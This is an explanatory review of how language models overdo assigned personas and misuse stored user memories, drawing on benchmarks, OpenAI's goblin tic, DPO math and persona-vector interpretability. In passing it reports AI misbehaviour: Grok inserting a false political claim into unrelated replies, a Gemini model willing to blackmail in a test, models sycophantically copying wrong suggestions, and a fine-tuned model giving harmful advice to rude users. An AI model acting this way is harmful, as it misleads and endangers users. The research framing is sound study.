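| Model | Misapplied, default prompt | Misapplied, selective prompt | Rightly applied, default prompt | Rightly applied, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
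| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that always apply, and that models which follow preferences more also misapply them more. The second claim fits Mistral 7B, which misapplied only 38% of preferences but also applied only 50% of the suitable ones. It doesn't fit the four models in the table. By default, they correctly applied almost the same share of suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. Some models are evidently much better than others at distinguishing when a preference applies.

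The selective prompt also worked far better than the similar instruction had on Mistral-7B in 2024. The effect of reasoning depended on the prompt. Under the default prompt, reasoning made models apply more preferences, both appropriate and inappropriate ones. Under the selective prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B misapplied fewer preferences than the ordinary version and correctly applied more. Reasoning may help a model do what the prompt emphasizes, in which case it would make the model more selective only when the prompt asks for that.

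Yoon and colleagues compared five models by type of preference, and emojis and nicknames were the hardest for all five to suppress. GPT-5.2 usually managed to leave out an unsuitable role or style. If assigned characters behave similarly, a model could still use a catchphrase in a serious reply after toning down the rest of the character. Members of the research team did the annotation and kept only clear cases, so the results don't cover cases where people would disagree.

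### Questions that resemble the user's interests

*OP-Bench* covers three kinds of over-personalization: irrelevance, repetition of the same memory across different questions, and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. Its 1,700 test items concern 20 users whose profiles come from long recorded dialogues. It tests irrelevance with the unrelated and baiting questions mentioned earlier. For example, a keen cook asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, and a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover.

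The benchmark combines six models with four memory systems. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 means no over-personalization:

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.1 |
| Plain retrieval of similar passages | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 |

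Models without memory scored near-perfectly on irrelevance, as expected, because they have no stored information to misapply. Among the systems with memory, plain retrieval did best, and those that summarize users into profiles did worse. Adding memory lowered the total score of all six models, by 26% to 61%.

The design makes these scores look worse than they would in ordinary use. The prompt cast the model as the user's friend and encouraged it to add personal touches where relevant. Annotators also kept a question only if they found the reply with memory inappropriate compared with the reply without it. The scores therefore describe difficult cases and don't measure how often over-personalization occurs.

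Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) also chose difficult questions for *PersistBench*, using an automated search for ones that made models fail. They gave 18 models memories from one part of a user's life and a question about another. A model failed a question if any of its three replies used the memories inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53%, but rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

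When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the memories at random between items, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models seem to mention a memory only when something links it to the question, such as a shared phrase or a broad common theme. If they mentioned whatever was in their prompts, the swap should have made little difference. Near-scope requests are hard because of these links.

GPT-5.2's 4% is far lower than the 41% of unsuitable preferences that it misapplied in *BenchPreS*. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but leaving out an irrelevant fact may be easier for a model than dropping a way of speaking. Identity instructions usually include both personal facts and a way of speaking.

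### Filtering memories and teaching restraint

A developer could withhold irrelevant memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a set threshold. Raising the threshold to 60% cut leakage failures from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a separate model chose the memories, leakage failures fell to 31%, and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

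Filters work less well on baiting questions, because the irrelevant memory resembles the question. The best filter in *OP-Bench* for GPT-4o-mini with MemU used worked examples to show the model how to judge relevance. It raised the score on unrelated questions from 38.0 to 79.5, but on baiting questions only from 37.4 to 49.8. With plain retrieval, the same filter lowered the baiting score from 59.0 to 50.0. The more effective filters also often reduced performance on a separate test of remembering the user, by up to 8.5%.

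A model can mostly keep memories out of responses where they don't belong and still use them when they help. In *PersistBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked memories in 18% of cases and failed to make full use of helpful ones in only 2%. GPT-4o leaked them slightly less often, in 13% of cases, but failed to make full use of helpful ones in 53%.

Later work has tried to improve the model's judgement without removing information. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped the memories in the prompt by area of life instead of listing them all together. Their best format reduced leakage by 8.8% on average across seven models, a modest gain from a very simple change. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model, which scores replies for use in training. It learns from users' preferences between replies that use stored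 memories about them in different ways. Like C3PO, this approach uses examples to teach the limits of personalization.

### Results for newer models

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2026 on 200 synthetic users based on more than a million anonymized social media interactions. Some configurations had the user's full history in the prompt, and others had only a compact memory the model had written from it. The Claude models searched files containing the history. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the five over-personalization tasks.

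| Configuration | General questions | Questions near a sensitive event | Personal context now unwelcome | Repeated use of one preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full history | 85.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.5, written memory | 77.9 | 63.1 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 75.1 | 38.0 | 59.7 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written memory | 78.0 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, file search | 87.3 | 73.1 | 83.4 | 80.5 |
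| Claude Sonnet 4.6, file search | 81.9 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 92.5 |

No configuration reached 90, even on general questions that needed no personalization. The sensitive events included divorces, surgery and job losses, and the model had to answer helpfully without alluding to them. All eight configurations scored between 60 and 85 on the fifth task, repetition in a social media feed. Opus 4.8 had the best score on general questions and the lowest on repetition in chat, so a model can be good at leaving out irrelevant facts and still overuse a relevant one.

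Jiang and colleagues use the term "over-personalization tax" for the risk that a model that gets better at using personal context will also misuse it more. The written memory increased over-personalization in GPT-5.5 but reduced it in Gemini 3.5 Flash. To find out why, they added 40 raw posts about sensitive events to the written memory. Gemini's restraint score fell by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed each score by less than a point.

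In another test, the models exchanged memories. GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's memory than with its own, and Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the size of these effects, but both show the same direction. Gemini's improvement therefore didn't come from writing a safer memory. The two models respond differently to the same kind of text, so a developer can't assume a format that restrains one model will restrain another.

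### An instruction that reached unrelated replies

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a public example of a scope failure when it began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the genocide claim as false. One of the questions, about a shortstop's statistics, came from a baseball podcast, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

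xAI said that an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt early on 14 May had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI reversed it. xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor the bot around the clock, according to SpaceDaily.

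xAI described the instruction but didn't quote it. If it covered only questions about that topic, Grok applied it far out of scope. If it told Grok to raise the topic whenever possible, Grok did as instructed. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, but a chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence of the wording. The instruction also concerned a political subject, so the case shows how far one line in a shared prompt can spread but says little about assigned identities.

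### Does an instruction without limits apply everywhere?

When an instruction states no limits, a model could reasonably take it to apply always. This is partly right for identities, because an operator who writes "You are Mara" wants Mara to answer the spreadsheet questions too, and a model playing a tutor has failed if it reverts to the default Assistant. But the model can remain Mara throughout the conversation without mentioning ships in every answer.

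Missing limits on where an instruction applies can't explain all the failures. Stephan and colleagues used feedback that specified where it applied, and Mistral-7B still applied it elsewhere. Models also bring stored facts, such as "the user is vegetarian", into answers that don't need them, and these facts aren't instructions.

People usually work out the limits of a request from its purpose. Someone who enjoys jokes in everyday chat presumably doesn't want them in a letter to a court. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots, using a theory of how listeners infer what a speaker means. It contrasts an assistant that adds stored preferences to the question with one that first uses the question to infer whether they apply. In *BenchPreS*, all three annotators agreed on 94.3% of the candidate preferences. This is some evidence that people find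 the limits obvious, although the researchers had chosen cases they expected to be clear.

The selective prompt in the same study gives the best support for the "always" reading. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication from 86% to 13% and barely affected its use of the preferences that belonged. Gemini could evidently tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, since otherwise it would have dropped both, but by default it treated an open-ended preference as an instruction for every message. An operator may be able to prevent much of this by adding a sentence about when a trait applies. That won't be enough for every model, since DeepSeek V3.2 still misapplied 41% of unsuitable preferences when the prompt told it to leave them out.

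## How training strengthens and spreads a mannerism

A habit that a model learned in training remains when an operator changes the system prompt. The best-documented example is ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. In April 2026, OpenAI traced them to the training of one optional ChatGPT personality, but by then they were also appearing for users who had never selected it.

### Tracing the goblins

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. A large percentage increase in a rare word can still be a small change, and the figures didn't alarm the company at the time.

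The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time creature words were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt began, "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." It also included instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response with Nerdy as without it.

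That concentration doesn't prove that training went wrong, since a prompt that asks for playfulness could bring out goblins in any model. An audit of the reinforcement learning gives stronger evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a signal unaffected by creature words should have done so in roughly half. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

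The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the company found that creature words increased over training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. The absolute increase in those samples could still be much smaller. For example, if the share of Nerdy replies mentioning goblins doubled from 4% to 8%, the share of other replies mentioning them might double from 0.05% to 0.1%, and most users would not notice the change.

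OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the replies it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step matters because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its examples, including any tics in them, whatever caused those tics. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Investigators also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

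*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a dataset built to reproduce this step. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a prompt that combined Nerdy's opening sentence with an instruction to always include a goblin. The model then answered ordinary user messages, and the researchers kept only the answers that included one. One answer, to a user who asked what time it is in Perth, mentions "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". Fine-tuning on such an answer teaches a model to mention goblins when asked the time.

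### What the fixes changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured mentioning them and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex.

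The company then added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that it forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction explicitly limits when the model may mention creatures, but it suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that launches Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back. LM Arena, a site where users compare models, ran GPT-5.5 with no such instruction. According to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, LM Arena confirmed the phenomenon with a plot of creature words in successive GPT models.

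Filtering the training data may also fail to remove a trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated unwanted traits that Google's Gemini had picked up from supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For these two traits, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the replies removed the trait, but dropping the prompts from the data did not. The remaining examples were evidently enough to produce the trait. One hypothesis is that they contain versions of it too mild for a filter to catch.

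A filter for the word "goblin" has the same weakness, because it leaves the broader whimsical style in place. Removing the reward should help more, since it changes the model that writes the next round of examples. But OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show how well the two measures worked in later models.

### What remains unexplained

The audit and the tracking make it very likely that the Nerdy reward strengthened the habit, but they don't show how much of it the reward caused. Testing that directly would require repeating the training without the reward, and OpenAI reports no such run. The evidence from GPT-5.5 is also inconclusive. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of creatures, and its training began before OpenAI removed the reward, so either could have sustained the goblin habit.

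It is also unclear whether the reward favored goblins themselves or playful writing that happened to mention them more often. Comparing outputs with and without the word can't separate these possibilities, but a researcher could do so by taking a highly rewarded reply, replacing the goblin with a plain noun and scoring it again.

The reward also doesn't explain why creatures appeared at all, because this kind of training can only promote what the model already produces occasionally. The published parts of the Nerdy prompt encourage whimsy but don't mention goblins, and OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an early guess that a model trying too hard to write well, without understanding good writing, fixates on one or two tricks. That would explain why the model developed a tic, but not why the tic involved creatures.

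### Mannerisms that accompany success

A mannerism can spread even if it has no effect on the reward. Soviet researchers who bred silver foxes only for tameness also got floppy ears and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the equivalent effect in language models with an equation from evolutionary biology.

Let *s* be 1 if a reply contains a goblin and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of *s* is the share of replies with goblins. Let ω be the probability of a reply after a training update divided by its probability before. The change in the share is then

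Δ(share) = E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] = Cov(ω, *s*)

where E is the average over replies before the update. The second step holds because ω always averages 1. This is the Price equation for a trait that depends only on the text of a reply. For example, suppose that 10% of replies contain a goblin, and an update makes each of them 18% more likely and every other reply 2% less likely. The share rises by 1.8 points, to 11.8%. Why those replies gained doesn't matter. They may have gained because they were correct, or funny, or because they mentioned goblins. If no reply contains a goblin, *s* is always 0 and the share can't rise.

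Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a remark that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers trained three models on each of five versions of the task, which differed in how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. They then gave the models wrong suggestions and measured how often the models followed them.

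Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time ignored wrong suggestions. But one of the three models trained at 50%, and two of the three at each of 75% and 90%, learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion. They had apparently learned to copy instead of calculating, although the reward did not favour agreement. The equation tracked the change closely, with an average final error below 0.016 in every version.

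The equation can account for a change between two checkpoints but can't forecast one, because ω is known only after the update. Models trained in the same way also differ, which suggests that chance plays a large part in whether a habit takes hold. A developer who repeated the Nerdy training might get a model that mentions goblins less often, or one that favors a different creature.

Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, though they didn't test this. A developer would need to know which trait to measure, and few people would have thought of goblins in advance.

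Rewards for personas are also biased toward visible markers, because a judge recognizes Mara the sea captain more easily by her "Ahoy, sailor!" than by her restraint. Training on the judge's scores makes these markers more common, even when the developer wanted to change the model's judgement.

### Preference training that overshoots the persona

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which C3PO uses to learn from pairs of better and worse replies, can have the same effect without a separate reward signal. To train in a persona, a developer can produce the pairs automatically. The model answers each request twice, with and without the persona prompt, and the persona reply always counts as better. Character training, which makes a set of traits part of a model's default behaviour, also uses DPO.

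Stephan and colleagues worked out what a model learns from pairs of this kind. With such labels, DPO behaves as though each reply *y* to a request *x* had earned the reward

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*_persona(*y*|*x*) / *p*_plain(*y*|*x*) ]

where *p*_persona and *p*_plain are the probabilities of the reply with and without the persona prompt. A reply earns a high reward if it is much more likely with the prompt than without it. The correct repair of a spreadsheet earns nothing, because the model would give it either way. The reward therefore measures how distinctive the persona is, and distinctiveness is also the first component of caricature in the CoMPosT method.

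The best possible model under this training gives each reply a probability proportional to

( *p*_persona / *p*_plain^(1−β) )^(1/β)

The parameter β determines how strongly training holds the model to the plain model it started from. With β = 2, the result is the geometric mean of the plain model with and without the persona prompt, so the model stops partway to the persona. With β = 1, the trained model writes exactly as the plain model would with the persona prompt, without needing it. With β below 1, the model goes past the persona, because the formula makes replies that were likely under the prompt even more likely and penalizes replies that the plain model would have given without it.

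In an invented example, Mara's catchphrase appears in 60% of persona replies and 10% of plain ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat replies as being of only two kinds, with the phrase and without it. For β = 0.5, their weights are

with the phrase: (0.6 / 0.1^0.5)² = 0.36 / 0.1 = 3.6

without it: (0.4 / 0.9^0.5)² = 0.16 / 0.9 ≈ 0.18

The phrase's share is 3.6 / 3.78, or about 95%. The developer wanted the captain to use her catchphrase in three replies out of five, but she uses it in nineteen out of twenty. The next table shows the same calculation for two more features, each taken separately.

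| Feature | Plain replies | Persona replies | Trained, β = 2 | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catchphrase | 10% | 60% | 29% | 60% | 95% |
| Creature metaphor | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 29% |
| Correct repair | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The creature metaphor increases by the largest factor, from one in fifty persona replies before training to more than one in four after, because it is so rare in plain replies. A reviewer who read twenty persona replies from before training would probably have seen no creature metaphors.

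These figures describe the end point of ideal training, with unlimited pairs and a model flexible enough to fit them. Real training runs for a limited number of steps and usually stops short of that point. Developers can add terms to the loss that change the end point, as C3PO does to protect answers outside an instruction's scope. The formula also assumes that the persona reply wins every time. If a judge preferred the plain reply wherever the catchphrase was out of place, the model would get some evidence about when to leave it out.

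The calculation shows how training can make a persona more exaggerated than any prompt did, even when the labels are all correct. It isn't a reconstruction of the goblin case, since OpenAI describes the Nerdy reward as part of reinforcement learning and doesn't mention DPO.

### Why a habit appears without its prompt

GPT-5.4 uses the same weights under every prompt, so a habit learned with the Nerdy prompt could also appear without it. The model could in principle have learned to use creature metaphors only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the Nerdy reward did not encourage this restriction, because it scored only replies written with that prompt.

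Training on many kinds of task may add to this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The paper is mainly about models that learn to seek reward, but its prediction may also apply to verbal tics. A creature metaphor fits an explanation of gravity as easily as a comment on somebody's code, so it could earn the Nerdy reward on almost any task.

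Resemblance between personas may also affect whether a mannerism spreads from one to another. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people, then tested in ordinary chats whether the Assistant had picked up the characters' habits. In one experiment, they trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In half the stories of each type, someone tells the character not to do something. Helpful characters respond by talking about bees, and dismissive ones by talking about crows. The researchers also trained models with the bees and crows swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

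When users told the trained Assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect. The gap was smallest, at roughly 30% versus 20%, when the rival characters were polite people asking for help. A system prompt that made the Assistant dismissive reversed the result, making the dismissive characters' habit more common. The model had therefore learned both habits, and the persona it was playing determined which one appeared more often.

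The Nerdy personality, a wise and enthusiastic "AI mentor", is close to the default Assistant. If the affinity effect also holds for reinforcement learning, a mannerism rewarded in Nerdy should carry over to the default Assistant more easily than one rewarded in a hostile or sarcastic character. The goblins fit this prediction, but testing it would require rewarding the same odd word in a friendly persona and in a dismissive one, then comparing how often the default Assistant used it.

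Developers may not be able to tell which characters the Assistant resembles just by looking. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the two groups of characters differed only in the university on their mugs, clothes or diplomas. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of characters from elite universities, such as Stanford, in 49.6% of conversations, and the habit of the others in 21.7%. Ordinary chats give no sign that the Assistant is more like a Stanford graduate than a Middle Tennessee State graduate.

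A trained habit doesn't always spread beyond the condition it was trained under. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, in 100 of which a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who turned rude, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. It never gave harmful advice to polite users. Unlike the Nerdy reward, this training included contrasting examples. In the other 5,900 stories, nobody insults the helper and the advice stays good, which may have taught the model to give harmful advice only after an insult.

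The experiments used supervised fine-tuning and artificial habits, so they can't show how reinforcement learning spreads a real one. But they do show that a model can pick up a trait that is barely visible in its training data. In another set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets and never complains, but the narration hints at reluctance, for example by describing fingers that pause over the keys. A filter that searched the dialogue for complaints about spreadsheets would have found nothing to remove. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

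## What happens inside the model when a persona is adopted

A chat model has the same weights whether it speaks as the default Assistant or as Mara. The only difference is in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. The model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's state is a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and have found directions in that space that correspond to character traits.

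### Finding the direction of a trait

The usual method comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure. Researchers write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair inducing the trait and the other suppressing it. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt, which produces 200 replies. The researchers then average the activations *a* at one layer over each set of replies and subtract:

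*v* = (average *a* under trait-inducing prompts) − (average *a* under trait-inhibiting prompts)

The result, *v*, is the persona vector. Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so the subtraction largely cancels the topics and leaves the difference in manner. Researchers can use the vector to measure a trait or to change it. The position of an activation along the vector is (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|, where |*v*| is the vector's length. Activation steering replaces *a* with

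*a* + α*v*

while the model writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 4) in blunt replies and (1, 1) in tactful ones. The persona vector for bluntness would be the difference, (4, 3), which has a length of 5. A token with the activation (2, 4) would have a position along this vector of (2 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 5, or 4. Steering with α = 0.5 would move the activation to (4, 5.5) and raise its position to 6.5.

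A vector of this kind could reflect the particular characters in the prompts instead of the trait. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) tested this for 388 traits by extracting several vectors for each trait, using different pairs of characters who rate high and low on it. Vectors for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors for different traits. Much of a trait's vector is therefore shared across characters, but it still depends considerably on which characters are used.

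A developer could catch an overdone persona before anyone talked to it if a system prompt's position along a trait's vector predicted how strongly the trait would show in conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a chatbot design tool around this idea in *Neural Transparency*, using the small model Llama-3.2-3B. To check the vectors, they had another model write 25 system prompts for each trait, requesting the trait at levels from 1 to 5, and measured the activation at each prompt's last token. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the prompts' positions for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity. It explained 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination (making things up).

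The position thus reflects how much of a trait the prompt requests, before the model has written anything. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that fit best on the same prompts. The figures also compare the position only with the level requested, so they don't measure overexpression, which is a gap between that level and the level shown in the replies. Shorter prompts produced more extreme positions than longer ones with equivalent content. If replies follow the same pattern, a short character description could make a persona more exaggerated through brevity alone, even if it left no gaps for the model to fill.

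### The Assistant and its opposite

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to whole characters. Three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each played 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For every role, each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers discarded replies that didn't express the role and averaged the activations of the rest, so that each role became a point in the model's activation space.

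They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction was almost the same in all three models, with the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the professional extreme of this direction, but well inside the range on the other leading directions.

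The Assistant Axis, a closely related direction, is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the role-played characters. In a comparison with vectors for 240 traits in Qwen, "grounded" and "transparent" were at the Assistant's end, and "dramatic" and "enigmatic" were at the other. Becoming less like the Assistant therefore seems to partly overlap with becoming more dramatic. This could explain why models so easily overdo a pirate persona, since "pirate" was among the roles least similar to Qwen's default persona.

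To test what the axis does, Lu and colleagues steered the models along it. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which a model normally plays while still saying that it is an AI. These are two of Qwen's answers:

| Role and question | Without steering | Steered away from the Assistant | Steered further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist: "Where did you come from?" | Developed in China by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab | Born in São Paulo, where the city's pulse follows the markets | Talks of making "sense of this world" and finding the answer that sets people free |
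| Debugger: "What is your name?" | Qwen, a large language model | Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience | C-17, a coder who prays to "the god of the code" |

Even with moderate steering, the model playing an economist answered a question about its birthplace with a remark about markets. With stronger steering, it stopped talking about economics and took on a mystical voice. When steered away from the Assistant persona, Qwen tended to invent human lives for itself and Gemma to adopt nonhuman characters, while Llama did both about equally. At the extreme, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

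The mystical voice seems to appear when the model moves away from the Assistant. It isn't an exaggeration of the assigned role, because nothing in "You are an economist" calls for mysticism. If a persona prompt also moves the model away from the Assistant, a character unlike the Assistant could sound theatrical even when nothing in its description calls for it.

Steering can't show that prompts do this, because it adds the same vector at every token and can produce activations that no prompt would. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering makes text incoherent, and does so sooner when it amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed even when the text was incoherent. Some of the mystical prose may therefore result from steering too strongly. The map of roles is better evidence about prompting, since prompts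 produced all 275 characters. It shows that prompted roles differ along the axis, but doesn't show that the axis makes them dramatic.

Steering and training can also work differently, even when they target the same behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned models to give unsafe advice on one topic, updating only three layers at a time. Training later layers generally made the behaviour spread less to other topics. When they instead steered one of the models towards unsafe advice, steering the middle layers had the strongest effect, and the spread didn't decline with depth. A system prompt may work differently from both steering and training.

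A gentler intervention is activation capping, which changes an activation only if it passes a threshold. Lu and colleagues used it to keep models from moving too far from the Assistant. It cut harmful replies to prompts that assign malicious personas by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. They mention that the same formula can set a maximum instead of a minimum. A maximum on the vector for an assigned trait could in principle tone down an exaggerated reply and leave a mild one unchanged, but they didn't test this.

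### What personas share with the Assistant

An activation combines information about topic, grammar, tone and speaker, and a single axis can't separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each of a model's activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as dogs or a childlike tone.

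*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-3-4B using autoencoders with dictionaries of about 65,000 features. The model replied to emotional everyday messages as the default Assistant or as one of four characters: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog named Poppy. Each character's system prompt was one short sentence. In a third setting, the model wrote stories. The researchers collected 42,500 replies in total, each 50 tokens long.

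The researchers examined an early, a middle and a late layer, looking at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's and at the words "I" and "you". They kept a feature only if it differed between settings and was active in at least 40% of samples between turns, or 60% for the pronouns. Features found between turns also had to persist when the wording changed, such as from "You are" to "Respond as".

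The researchers then strengthened and weakened each remaining feature on 12 test prompts, and an LLM judge described how the replies changed. They discarded features without a consistent effect and checked the judge's descriptions by hand. This left 529 features out of roughly 69,000 across the three layers. Some of these affected grammar or layout, reflected the emotions in the messages or had no clear pattern, but about half fell into four groups:

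- narrative features, which make the writing more vivid and literary
- tone features, which make it, for example, formal or gritty
- concept features, which introduce a subject such as animals or teaching
- Assistant features, which bring out the Assistant's habits or its identity as an AI

A consistent effect is weak evidence on its own. When Danilov and colleagues repeated the steering with random directions, 40% to 72% of them passed the same test, depending on the layer. But most of the random effects were hard to classify, and none brought out the Assistant.

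The next table shows how often three of the features were active.

| Effect of strengthening the feature | Default Assistant | Four personas | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's emotions | 99.5–100% | 99.5–100% | 2.2% or less |
| Immersion, mainly as a reply begins | 7.7% | 91–100% | 100% |
| Immersion, throughout a character's speech | 4.3% | 45–100% | 100% |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of Assistant features and adds an immersive state and content of its own. This added content increases in later layers. The Assistant and all four characters shared 24 features in the early layer but only nine in the late layer. By the middle layer, Jamy had features that the researchers labeled "hard work" and "gritty", and Poppy had "young child" and "childlike". None of these words is in the prompts, which describe Jamy only as a janitor at a CD store and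 Poppy only as a dog. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model fills in a short description with stereotypes.

The immersive state looks much like overexpression. When a user says an airline has agreed to pay for a broken luggage handle, Jamy wipes a shelf before answering, and Poppy wags her tail until her whole body wiggles. Strengthening the two immersion features adds literary flourishes and mannerisms to a character, while weakening them simplifies the character and brings back the Assistant's way of speaking, as if the Assistant were trying to portray somebody. The same state may therefore help make very different characters theatrical.

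The immersion feature that accompanies speech was active in only 45% of Jane's samples, compared with at least 97.5% for the other personas, and her style was the closest to the Assistant's. A model can evidently play a character with little of this immersion, which may be how integration appears in the model's internal activity.

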